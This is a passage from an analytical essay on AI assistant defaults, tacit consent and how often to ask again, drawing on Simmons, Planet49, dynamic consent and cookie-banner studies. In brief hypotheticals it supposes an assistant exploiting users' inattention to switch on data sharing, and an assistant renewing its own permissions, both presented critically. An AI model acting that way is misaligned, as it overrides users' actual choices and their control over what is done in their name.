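Asking users works much better than giving everyone the same default when their preferences vary and they understand the question. It wastes their time when nearly everyone agrees, and if a third of users misjudge the question, it does slightly worse than a default that most of them don't want. Asking is probably better for a setting about Friday meetings, since people differ and know their own diaries. Users could misjudge a question about training on their conversations that often unless the company explains it well.

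It is hard to determine what informed people would choose. A company could carefully explain a setting to a random sample of users and ask them to choose. But the economist Robert Sugden, in *Why Incoherent Preferences Do Not Justify Paternalism* (2008), questions whether planners can identify a coherent preference behind people's mistakes. The 60% who like whatever they are used to may not have one. A default chosen to suit the majority can also harm the minority. Lemken gives the example of making a greener electricity contract the default in Germany, which might be better overall but leave some households paying more for something they don't value.

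Personalised defaults look best in the table only because its figures are based on an assistant that guesses well. In the first column, asking would be better if more than about 12% of the guesses were wrong. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein et al., 2008) describes defaults based on what a company knows about a customer, the customer's past choices, or the customer's current decisions. The Friday routine relies on past choice, but on very little evidence of it.

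Good guesses also require information about the user that they may not want the assistant to have. And an assistant that can predict what someone wants can probably also predict what they will put up with. For example, it could turn data sharing on only for people who never open the settings menu, and very few of them would complain. The case for personalisation therefore depends more than the others on whose interests the assistant serves.

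### When the company has an interest of its own

The employer in Carroll and colleagues' model wants what is best for its staff. Companies that make assistants also want data, usage and revenue. Users often benefit from the same things, so these motives don't make every default suspect. One way to check a default is to ask whether the company would still have chosen it with nothing to gain.

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI assistant. People could tag any adult's public Instagram account and use that person's likeness in their pictures, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reported that photos on all public accounts were available to the tool automatically. People began sharing instructions for opting out, and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union,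 urged its members to change their settings.

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In a notice added to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), it said it had meant "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced". (Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out* (2026) called the tool "now-paused", but Meta's words were "no longer available".)

Account holders could opt out, but the default could hardly have been for their benefit, because other people got to make the pictures. Someone who had never opened Meta AI also had little chance to find out that they could opt out. Libertarian paternalism is a theory about helping the person who chooses, so it does not justify a default that uses one person's likeness for someone else's amusement. The Friday routine has a milder version of this problem, since its refusals go to colleagues who agreed to nothing.

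Public protest reversed Meta's default within three days. That is encouraging, but the protest depended on the feature involving people's faces and on a Hollywood union's support. A default about search queries is unlikely to get the same attention.

Apple handled a similar conflict of interest better when it asked users for recordings. When it introduced its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features, Apple wrote that it did "not use our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train them. According to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, Apple changed a later version of that promise in late August 2026, adding an exception for people who explicitly choose to help. The iOS 27 screen offering "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now" followed in September.

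Apple had already been asking users to share recordings to improve Siri and dictation. According to press reports that Tsai collected, it still gathers the same type of data but now also uses it to train the foundation models. Apple asked everyone who turned on Siri AI for permission instead of trying to stretch the old permission to cover the new purpose, even though asking probably yields less data than an opt-out setting would.

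An active choice removes the preselected answer, but the designer can still favour one. MacTechNews reports that the consent button on the screen is blue and prominent, while the refusal is grey and sits below it. Lemken describes a study in Indonesia in which tourists had to answer a request for a donation to a conservation group. Naming a typical amount seemed to affect them more than whether they had to agree or disagree with giving it.

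Apple asks users whether they want to help improve Siri, but a related setting is on by default. Apple says in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that it stores search requests, including those made through Siri, and uses them to improve Search, Siri and related features. To stop this, users have to turn off "Help Apple Improve Search". Apple says Siri data isn't linked to a person's Apple Account, which makes this less serious. Still, someone who taps "Not Now" on a screen about improving Siri could reasonably think they had declined to help improve Siri.

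Consent given on one device can also extend to others. Under the older sharing setting, if Siri is on, Apple applies the answer a person gives when setting up an iPhone to any new connected device they set up with that phone. An answer given for a phone can therefore cover a kitchen speaker. The owner can change the setting on each device, but other people in the kitchen may not know the setting exists.

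In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) explains that once a user enables Siri AI, Apple combines it with Spotlight, the phone's search tool, so people who pull down on the screen to look for a contact also invoke Siri. He grants that the new Siri is arguably better at finding things on the phone, though it needs deeper access to the phone to do so. The company's interest and the user's may well coincide in this case. Many people would probably choose a better search tool, so making it the default is easier to defend than sharing data by default. The default would be easier still to defend if people could have the new Siri and keep the old search.

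Lemken's review also suggests why companies might prefer setting a default to asking users. Some studies tested an unfavourable default, an active choice and a default favouring the desired option. In these, moving from the active choice to the favourable default generally changed behaviour more than moving from the unfavourable default to the active choice. A company will therefore tend to get more people to use a feature by turning it on by default than by asking them. It has less to lose by asking if it thinks users would want the feature.

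### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Many of an assistant's defaults are habits of the model, so the rules that companies publish for their models' behaviour matter too. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) presents OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, as a formal framework for how its models behave. In the article, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. This policy is close to Thaler and Sunstein's third premise.

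OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists human agency and faithfulness to what people intend among five central values. Under the update, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people intend. For the Friday user, this favours "accept the review with finance this Friday" over a "sure" from six months earlier. It gives less guidance when the new manager sends an invitation and the user has said nothing about her.

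Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with acting unasked. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, stay within what they have asked for and authorised, and hold what it does without instructions to a higher standard than what it does on request. To avoid constant interruptions on long tasks, it suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working without waiting, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and save pauses for moments like the one just before a destructive action.

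By that standard, the user had asked the assistant to decline the first Friday invitation. Declining the new manager's invitation comes closer to acting without instructions, because nothing in the original exchange was about her. Leaving her invitation unanswered and mentioning it to the user would be easier to reverse than a refusal.

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can happily depend on Claude for that. It is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The test works well in these cases because the person's aim came before the reliance. It is harder to apply to someone who has depended on a routine for eight months and now approves of it, because the reliance may have produced the approval, as the circularity objection holds.

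Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mainly cover what the model does, so a model could follow them perfectly while the company designed its settings menu on other principles. This could happen with Anthropic's default on training and OpenAI's default on ad personalisation. Either company could have had the assistant ask users for their choice.

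## Whether leaving a routine in place counts as consent

A company that never asked its users can still claim that they agreed, because they could have objected and didn't. The Friday user has let the assistant decline meetings for eight months without complaint. Whether this counts as agreement depends on what kind of consent the company means, and on whether a user can give it by staying silent.

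### Four kinds of consent

The user gave express consent by typing "sure", which was meant to convey agreement. People give tacit consent by staying silent or inactive where everyone understands silence as agreement. Both are actual consent, since the person has agreed in each case.

Doctors appeal to presumed consent when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, and some governments appeal to it when they count everyone who hasn't objected as an organ donor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. One is that the person has presumably agreed, which is usually untrue, since people don't agree to donate their organs by failing to carry a card that forbids it. The other is that the person would presumably have agreed if asked. That may well be true, but it is a claim about hypothetical consent.

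The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three versions of hypothetical consent: what fully rational people would agree to, what real people would agree to if pressed for an answer, and what they would have agreed to if they had been able to answer. Only the last seems to be a genuine justification by consent. A doctor who treats an injured, unconscious stranger can rely on it, but an AI assistant usually can't, because it can message the user and ask.

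Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, is more hopeful about hypothetical consent. He distinguishes two concerns about autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly about whether what happens in a person's life fits with what they care about, while sovereignty is about who has the final say. Knowing what a user would have agreed to helps with nonalienation, and for small details that may be all anyone wants. If an assistant correctly guesses that its user would like it to propose another time when it declines an invitation, the user has little to complain about. But a correct guess doesn't give the user the final say, which most people would want when the decision is whether to turn down their own manager.

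### When silence is an answer

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons gives a clear example of tacit consent. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. On this view, the members have consented to the new time by doing nothing, and their tacit consent is no weaker than express consent.

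Simmons asked whether people consent to a government by living under it, and he set five conditions for silence to count as consent. The first is that the situation must clearly call for consent and the person must know that it does. The Friday user knew this on the day of the offer. Since then, the assistant hasn't indicated that not objecting would count as agreeing again, and a user who has forgotten the routine doesn't know there is anything to agree to. People also misjudge what their own inaction means. In research on cookie banners, 52.2% misunderstood what closing one does.

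Simmons also requires a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, a known way to object, and a clear end to that period. The chairman allows a few seconds for objections, but the Friday user can object at any time, so the user has never reached a point at which saying nothing meant yes. Silence in month eight could just as well mean that the user is still deciding.

Under the remaining two conditions, objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely bad consequences, such as dismissal or imprisonment. A board that recognised only objections made by back handspring would fail the first condition, so it couldn't count its members' silence as consent. The Friday routine meets both, since the user only has to type a sentence to object and would lose only the free afternoons.

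Leaving the Friday routine in place doesn't show that the user consents to it, because nobody has asked them a question to which silence could be an answer. This holds even though the user can easily leave, which is how companies often defend a default.

Simmons's condition about consequences is rather lax for consumer products. He had governments in mind, and he thinks a board member's silence would still count as consent if the member feared that objecting would mean losing a lift to the station. By that standard, Google's users could have consented by silence to training on their data, even when refusing meant giving up their search history, if they had read and understood the email.

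An assistant could meet all five conditions. In November it might write, "I've declined 31 Friday meetings since March. I'll continue until the end of June unless you tell me not to by Monday, and if you don't reply I'll take that as a yes." A user who reads this and doesn't reply by Monday has tacitly consented to the routine until the end of June. But the assistant can't tell from silence whether the user read the message, and a user who never opened it hasn't consented.

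In *Unintentional Consent* (2015), Edward questions whether consent requires awareness, using a version of the example in which one board member has stopped listening. One reason to say he has still consented is that the others can hardly plan around his daydreaming. He also has a duty to pay attention at board meetings, and the chairman has good reason to think everyone heard him. Users, however, have no duty to keep track of an assistant's routines, and if the assistant hasn't mentioned a routine since March, there is no reason to think the user is following along.

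Users do other things that seem to show agreement. Suppose the Friday user books a weekly piano lesson for Fridays at three, or tells a friend how pleasant the free afternoons are. Simmons would say that these acts *imply* consent but are not *signs* of it. An act is a sign of consent only if, given the conventions, it expresses an intention to consent. The lesson and the remark are good evidence that the user would say yes if asked, but the user did neither in order to give the assistant permission.

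Some acts also bind people as if they had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, perhaps out of fairness, even if they never agreed to. Similarly, a user who noticed the assistant's refusals and happily used the time they freed up can hardly disown them when a colleague complains. Accepting the benefit makes the user partly responsible for what the assistant has done so far, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to continue.

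### What a kept setting reveals

Even where silence isn't consent, it can be evidence of what a user wants. Suppose 60% of users want a setting and all of them keep it. Let r be the share of the *other* users who keep it too. The probability that someone who has kept the setting wants it is then

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × r)

| Share of users who don't want the setting but keep it (r) | Share of all users who keep it | Probability that a user who has kept it wants it |
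|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 96% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 20% | 68% | 88% |
| 0% | 60% | 100% |

When most unwilling users leave a setting in place, the fact that a user has kept it tells us very little about whether they are willing. Suppose 60% of users are willing to have the setting on, and all of them keep it. If 90% of the unwilling users also keep it, learning that a user has kept it raises the probability that they are willing only from 60% to 62.5%.

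If 60% of users want a default setting and none of them turn it off, keeping the setting is much better evidence that a user wants it when 68% of users keep it than when 96% do, because the 68% includes fewer people who don't want it. A company might still be proud of the higher figure and worried by the lower one. In this example, turning the setting off always shows that a user doesn't want it, however many others leave it on.

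The result also depends on how many users want the setting. If only 20% want it and 20% of the others keep it, there is a 56% chance that someone who has kept it wants it. So when a setting is unpopular, keeping it can be poor evidence that a user wants it, even if most users who don't want it change it. In practice, users often keep settings they don't want, as did the people who kept Bing out of inertia.

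Even if r were zero, so that everyone who kept the Friday routine wanted it, wanting it wouldn't amount to giving permission. A person can also agree to something he doesn't want. At the board meeting, one member may hate early starts and stay silent because he doesn't want to be the only one to complain. His silence is little evidence of what he wants, yet he has agreed to Tuesday at eight. Simmons draws the same distinction between approval, which is an attitude, and the consent that creates rights and duties, which is an act.

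When users leave a default in place through inattention or postponement, their silence doesn't show what they want. Only inattention prevents that silence from being consent, because an inattentive user doesn't know that anyone wants an answer. On Simmons's account, a user who reads the assistant's November message, means to say no and never gets round to it has consented to a routine they don't want. That harsh result is a reason to be careful about relying on silence even when it counts as consent.

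### Pre-ticked boxes in European law

European data protection law doesn't accept silence as consent. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

The leading case concerns a prize draw that the gaming company Planet49 ran on a German website in 2013. The entry form had two tick boxes. To enter, people had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to send them advertising. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked people on the sites of advertising partners. A German appeal court accepted the second box, partly because users would realise that they could remove the tick. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, and held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving a pre-ticked box alone isn't valid consent.

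The judges held that indicating one's wishes requires active behaviour. They also said that nobody can tell from a box left ticked whether the user agreed, because the user may not have read the text or even noticed the box. This is the problem of a high r. But the legal rule is stricter than the calculation. Even if a survey showed that 99% of people who left the box ticked wanted the cookies, leaving it ticked would not be active behaviour.

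The CJEU also held that consent must be specific, so pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't enough to consent to the cookies. And Planet49 had to tell people how long the cookies would operate, since a long or unlimited duration means collecting much more information about them. An assistant that sets up a rule with no end date without saying so omits the same kind of information.

Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, adds duties that continue after the yes. A company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. People may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also consider whether the company made its service conditional on data processing that the service didn't need. This is a good deal stricter than Simmons about the price of refusing. (The court didn't decide whether Planet49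 could make people accept advertising in order to enter, because the German judges hadn't asked.)

An opt-out default can still be lawful in Europe, because consent is only one of the grounds on which a company may process personal data, and the company may have another. Even then, it can't describe its users' inaction as consent under the GDPR.

### Using someone's data and acting in their name

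Consenting to data processing lets a company use information about the user, whereas letting an assistant decline meetings allows it to do something that other people will treat as the user's own act. If the assistant declines a meeting with finance, the finance team will assume that the user declined it.

Permission to act is close to what Simmons meant by consent. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his 1976 article, he defined consent as giving someone a special right to act where only the person consenting is normally free to act. Declining a user's meetings is an example of such an act, since normally only the user may do it.

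Permission to read a user's data and permission to act for the user are separate. A user may want an assistant to read their calendar and point out clashes, but still want to answer every invitation themselves. The two permissions also put different people at risk. A company that misuses someone's messages mainly harms that person, while an assistant that wrongly declines a budget review also inconveniences the colleagues who planned around the answer.

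The case for treating silence as consent is stronger, however, when the permission is to act. Suppose a manager once told her secretary to keep Friday afternoons free, and he has done so for three years. Nobody would say he lacks permission just because she hasn't repeated the instruction. But she talks to him every day and can see in her diary what he has turned down. She would also expect him to ask before refusing her new boss. An AI assistant that works out of her sight and doesn't know who her new boss is can't rely on her silence in the same way.

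### How long a yes lasts

Some consent is final once given. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can't take back a signed contract to sell a car or a vote they have cast. But patients who have agreed to an invasive treatment can change their minds, and doctors must usually stop if they do. Consent in medicine therefore seems to be partly a way for patients to keep control.

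The Friday routine is more like the treatment than the car. The assistant does something new in the user's name each week, so the user's consent must still hold each week. The user doesn't have to repeat it every Friday, just as a patient doesn't have to agree to every stitch, because consent can last until something ends it.

The user can withdraw consent entirely or in part, for example by telling the assistant to stop declining the manager's meetings but continue the rest of the routine.

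Consent can also expire. If the user and the assistant both understood the offer to cover one busy month, the permission ended after that month, regardless of what the assistant stored. The answer is less clear if the user meant only a month but just typed "sure" to an offer with no end date. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) notes that philosophers debate what determines which actions a person permits.

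A change in what the assistant does is easier to judge than a change in the user's circumstances. If an update extends the routine to Thursdays, the user's "sure" doesn't cover the new refusals. The original offer, as worded, does cover the new manager's invitations. Changed circumstances don't cancel consent by themselves. If someone lends a friend a flat for the summer and then loses their job, the loan still stands, though a considerate friend who hears the news will ask whether to leave. Likewise, an assistant that can tell the reason for a rule no longer holds should ask before relying on that rule.

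Forgetting a routine doesn't end consent to it either. People who no longer remember joining a donor register are still on it and haven't withdrawn their consent. But users who forget a routine won't think to cancel it, so they lose the control that continuing consent is supposed to provide.

### Consent that people can revise

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with biobanks, which keep blood samples and health data for years. When donors join, nobody knows which studies will use their samples. Asking donors again before each study, known as re-consent, is expensive, and many drop out because researchers can't find them. Biobanks often seek broad consent instead, in which donors accept general rules and let others choose the particular studies.

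Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, proposed giving each biobank donor an online page for managing consent. Donors can give different answers for different types of research, change them whenever they like, and read about how researchers have used their samples. Their answers stay attached to their samples and data when these go to other laboratories. Donors can also refuse a study they find objectionable without leaving the biobank. Critics fear that constant requests will wear donors out. Kaye and colleagues reply that donors can still choose broad consent and ask to hear nothing, then become more involved later.

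A health study in South Tyrol, Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. In *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report that 13,393 people joined. They had to answer every question on the consent form, with a study assistant there to help. Nearly all (99.7%) agreed to share coded data with research partners, and 86% agreed to the continued use of their samples and data if they died or became incapacitated.

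By 2018, only 22 participants, about one in 600, had changed any of their answers. The median change came 18 days after consent, which looks more like second thoughts than a response to years of new circumstances. The latest came after more than five and a half years.

Like Mozilla's 1%, these figures could mean that people were content with their choices or that they weren't paying attention, so a company could not use them alone to show that people rarely need to revise their consent. In a survey, participants said they valued being able to change their choices. Mascalzoni and colleagues also cite research on another group of biobank donors whose preferences changed over time.

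These participants' silence matters less than the Friday user's because they had first considered and answered specific questions about sharing, death and future contact, whereas the Friday user answered one short question that left out how long the rule would last. The South Tyrol researchers also asked again when their plans changed. In 2018 they began inviting people to new studies on the basis of their genes, which raised the issue of which results to report back. After consulting participants, they rewrote the question about reporting results for the follow-up visits.

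There is still little evidence on dynamic consent, and this account comes from people who run the study. *Evaluation of CTRL* (2023), a report on another dynamic consent platform, notes that critics still question whether the approach adds to participants' burden.

### Rules that bind a later self

People sometimes want to make it harder to change their minds later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some gamblers ban themselves from betting sites for a fixed period and can't lift the ban early. Patients sign advance directives about their care in case they become unable to decide.

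The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that directives that bind a future self can be perfectly consensual and autonomous. But some rights may be impossible to give up in advance, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. It also asks whether a woman should be able to sign a fully enforceable surrogacy contract, which would require her to hand over the baby even if she came to love it and wanted to revoke her consent.

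People who bind themselves in these ways expect that they may change their minds, and decide beforehand that their earlier judgement should take priority. The programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code did something similar, but the Friday user did not. An assistant should follow the later instruction unless the user has said something like "hold me to this even if I complain".

Even a deliberate commitment has less force with an assistant than in medicine. An advance directive takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, but a user who wants to accept a Friday meeting still can. A milder commitment may suit assistants better, such as a rule that lifts a day after the user asks. The delay would protect the user from a moment's weakness and still leave them the final say.

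### When not objecting is enough

One could reply that when a routine is low-stakes and easy to stop, as a calendar rule is, it is enough that the user hasn't objected by stopping it.

Medical ethics offers some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a busy nurse who realises that a patient knows very little about blood tests. Intuitively, she doesn't owe the patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a needle prick. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a similar idea for governments, treating tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. People don't always insist on specific consent either. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel et al., 2023) reports a survey of patient panel members. Respondents liked being able to manage changing preferences, but many also supported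 broader approval with an opt-out or an independent committee.

Most of an assistant's small decisions, such as how to word a refusal, don't need separate consent. But a decision being minor is a reason to act *without* consent, and it doesn't turn silence into consent. The difference affects how a company has to defend itself. If it says that a setting was too minor to ask about, people can check whether the setting really is minor, whereas saying that users agreed seems to settle the matter already.

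Stakes can also rise while a routine stays the same, as they did when the new manager arrived. The user's lack of objection may be enough for the assistant to decline an optional catch-up but not the manager's invitations, and the user may not know that the assistant has started declining those.

Some protections apply even when little is at stake. Medical staff may not force a blood test on someone who refuses it, or deliberately exploit a patient's ignorance. Similarly, an assistant should stop a routine as soon as the user says so, and its company should not count on users forgetting about it. Users may say they are happy with the routine when someone finally asks, but that is a weak defence if they are happy only because they have got used to it.

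### Renewing consent on a user's behalf

An assistant that knows its user well could save them the trouble of being asked whether to keep their routines. Each January it might review them, judge that the user would want to keep the Friday rule, and record their consent for another year.

In *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI*, Vrecar argues that letting an AI system decide what personal data to share undermines consent, which the GDPR requires to be a free, informed and unambiguous indication of the user's own wishes. Vrecar would let AI support the decision, for instance by explaining a privacy policy, but warns that it may explain the policy wrongly.

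The GDPR's definition of consent doesn't cover permission to decline meetings, but the assistant would still need authority to renew that permission, and the "sure" in March didn't include it. If an assistant could extend its own permissions anyway, an end date would mean nothing. A user who doesn't want to be asked about the routine again can say "every Friday until I tell you to stop", and the assistant won't need to renew the permission because it has no end date.

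An accurate prediction that a user would consent doesn't replace their actual consent. If a patient refuses a treatment that a highly reliable language model predicts they would later be glad to have had, the usual view in medical ethics is that doctors must still respect the refusal. An assistant that is 95% sure its user wants the Friday rule has good evidence of hypothetical consent, which it can use to decide how urgent it is to ask.

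Saying no on a user's behalf is easier to justify than saying yes. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, predict that automated agents may turn down privacy terms that users have said they object to. If an agent does this by mistake, the user may miss out on a service for a while, but the company gains no new right to their data. An assistant could likewise let an old permission lapse, but it would have to tell the user, who may be counting on that permission to protect the piano lesson.

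Agents that refuse terms will also miss some they should refuse. Pasquale and Carter mention an earlier system that detected 80% of potentially unfair clauses in online contracts. They worry more that technology companies could distribute lenient agents and rank stricter ones lower in their app stores. A company whose assistant renews its own routines has a similar conflict of interest, because it benefits when people keep using them.

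Asking the user avoids most of these problems, but it may not work for people who have come to rely on an assistant for most decisions. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that such users may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, that their agreement is no evidence of autonomy, and that AI systems should "never treat agreement as authorization" in these situations. Taken literally, this would prevent heavy users from giving an assistant permission for anything, which would hardly respect them. But someone used to saying yes will probably also say yes to "Shall I keep going?" An assistant would learn more by listing the meetings it has declined and asking which ones the user would have wanted to attend.

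## How often an assistant should ask again

Re-elicitation means asking the user again whether a default or routine should continue. Without it, a routine can run for years after its user has stopped wanting it. But someone who must confirm the same routine every week will soon say yes without reading the question, which is hardly better evidence of consent than silence. How long an assistant should wait before asking again depends mostly on how much harm an unwanted routine does and how carefully people answer.

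### A model of the interval

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Let c be the burden on the user of one question, r the rate at which users stop wanting a routine (0.2 means about one in five a year), and L the burden of living with an unwanted routine for a year. The assistant asks every T years.

The questions cost c/T a year. Between one question and the next, roughly a share rT of users change their minds. On average they do so halfway through the interval, so each of them has an unwanted routine for T/2 years before the assistant asks. The loss is rT × T/2 × L per interval, or rLT/2 per year. In total:

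yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(rL))

With c = $0.50, r = 0.2 and L = $20, the best interval is six months. If the unwanted routine costs $2,000 a year instead of $20, the best interval is about 18 days.

| Time between questions | Yearly cost if L = $20 | Yearly cost if L = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
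| About 18 days | $10.10 | $20.00 |
| 1 month | $6.17 | $22.67 |
| 3 months | $2.50 | $52.00 |
| 6 months | $2.00 | $101.00 |
| 1 year | $2.50 | $200.50 |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. For the $20 routine, asking twice or half as often as the ideal costs only 50 cents more a year. Putting both routines on the same schedule is a much bigger mistake. Asking every six months suits the $20 routine, but for the $2,000 routine it costs the user five times as much as the ideal interval would.

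The model leaves out people who notice an unwanted routine and stop it themselves. A long interval between questions does them less harm. The model best fits people like the third of search-engine users who seemed never to think about their default, because being asked may be the only thing that gets them to end a routine.

### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is approving requests with little thought because there are so many. Let q be the probability that a user really thinks about a question. If they don't, they approve it, and an unwanted routine continues until the next question. After a change of mind, the next question comes T/2 later on average. It takes 1/q questions on average to get one considered answer, and each question after the first adds another T. The unwanted routine therefore lasts T(1/q − 1/2), and the yearly cost becomes

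c/T + rLT(1/q − 1/2)

If users think about every question, q is 1 and this formula reduces to the earlier one. But suppose they think about only a tenth of monthly questions and about 80% of half-yearly ones. For the $20 routine, monthly questions then cost about $9.17 a year and half-yearly questions $2.50. A user who no longer wants the routine also keeps it longer with monthly questions, for another nine and a half months on average, compared with four and a half months with half-yearly ones.

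The formula is misleading if we treat q as fixed. At q = 0.1, the optimal interval is about six weeks, which seems to imply that an assistant should ask inattentive people more often. That would make sense if they ignored the question because it always came at a bad moment, but asking more often makes things worse if they ignore it because they get too many questions.

The number of questions also depends on how many routines a user has. If an assistant asks about each of forty routines every six months, the user has to answer 80 questions a year, or one every four or five days. The user may stop reading them, even if the assistant doesn't ask about any single routine too often.

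### A week of cookie banners

Nobody appears to have measured c, r, L or q for AI assistants. The count from the South Tyrol health study covers only changes that people made unprompted, so it can't be used to estimate r. A company could estimate r by asking random groups of users at different intervals. It could estimate q by including a routine the user never set up among those it asks about and seeing whether the user approves it.

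Cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask to track their visitors, provide a rough substitute for c. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied 563 Americans who had installed a browser extension that showed them its own cookie banners and passed their answers on to the websites where it could. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

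During ordinary browsing, participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a standard banner. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about 7 cents. Participants visited an average of 53 sites a week, so a banner on every site would take about $4 worth of their time each week.

Fifty cents is a more realistic cost for a question about a routine, because at the same wage it covers 50 seconds, enough to look through a list of declined meetings. If a question cost only 7 cents, the model's best interval for the $20 routine would fall from six months to about ten weeks, but 7 cents covers only seven seconds, which is barely enough to find the right button.

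The researchers tested for fatigue by showing half the participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. This made no significant difference to their choices. Farronato and colleagues caution that the contrast may have been too small, since the first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. The average participant also saw only about 22 banners during the week, far fewer than people see over several years.

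The share of banners that participants closed without choosing rose by about 2 percentage points a day during the week. The researchers think participants were probably losing interest in the study. Relative to participants' own earlier visits, the share rose by 2.3 points for every ten sites visited. Fatigue could explain this, but the order of visits wasn't random, so the study can't show whether it does.

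What people were doing when the banner appeared seems to have mattered more. They closed 8% of standard banners without making a choice when visiting the assigned sites, and 22% when browsing for their own purposes. An assistant will often ask its questions in the second situation, when people are trying to get something else done.

In the same study, 52.2% of people thought closing a cookie banner meant refusing cookies, while most American sites treat it as acceptance. If people misunderstand an assistant's question in the same way, they may ignore the question to stop a routine and extend the routine instead.

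The biggest improvement came from asking once, in the browser, and applying the answer to every site. The researchers estimate that this would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than the best design that asks on each site. Asking on each site would be as good only if people could answer in about 0.64 seconds. Even those who liked to give different sites different answers would benefit from a single choice. These figures come from a model in which the value of people's time depends on their income.

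An assistant could likewise ask one question about a group of routines, such as everything it declines on the user's behalf. But a broad answer could cover cases the user hasn't thought about, and in the permissions experiment, people who wrote broad rules had the weakest protection.

### Getting used to the question

Repetition had a clearer effect in the gambling experiments described earlier. People in those experiments drifted towards their usual type of choice within one session, whereas the cookie banners came from many different sites over a week. An assistant that checks on a routine repeats the same question, like the gambling experiments, but at much longer intervals. Neither study shows whether the repetition or the spacing would matter more.

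Research on security warnings suggests that spacing out repeated requests helps people keep paying attention to them. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they looked at warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell as the warnings repeated, but it recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing appearance.

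When an assistant asks again about a routine, listing what it has done since the last question is more useful than changing the question's colours, because it gives the user something new to read each time.

People still heed some warnings they have seen before. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined how people responded to browser warnings during normal use. Firefox users clicked through only about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, while Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people may have learned to dismiss them. If an assistant mostly asks again when nothing has changed, its users could learn to dismiss its questions too.

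People can also bring a habit of accepting consent requests from other software. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested variations of a consent request on 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more the request looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. An assistant's user may therefore be tired of consent questions before the assistant asks any.

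### Asking until the answer is yes

Companies can also repeat a question on purpose to wear people down. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the legal scholar Lauren Willis examined a US overdraft rule that took effect in 2010. Under the rule, banks could charge a fee for covering a cash withdrawal or one-off card purchase that exceeded the customer's balance only if the customer had opted in. By default, the bank would decline the transaction.

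Willis found that people gave up this default much more readily than pension defaults, and that those who gave it up may have been the ones it would have helped most. Employers usually want their staff to stay in the pension plan, but banks earned fees from customers who abandoned the overdraft default, so they had a strong incentive to keep asking. In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, nearly half of the customers who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the bank's messages.

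Even a small chance of giving in adds up over repeated requests. Suppose someone who doesn't want an option accepts 5% of requests for it, through weariness or by accident, and the company stops asking once they accept. With weekly requests, there is a 93% chance that they will accept within a year. With three requests a year, the chance is 14%.

Companies have much less reason to ask again after a yes. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's commentary on European proposals, points out that businesses gain little by asking again while someone's consent is still valid. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to ask too often after a no and too rarely after a yes. An assistant needs a minimum wait before it repeats an offer the user has refused, and a limit on how long it can continue a routine without checking.

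### Intervals in use

Existing rules set both kinds of limit.

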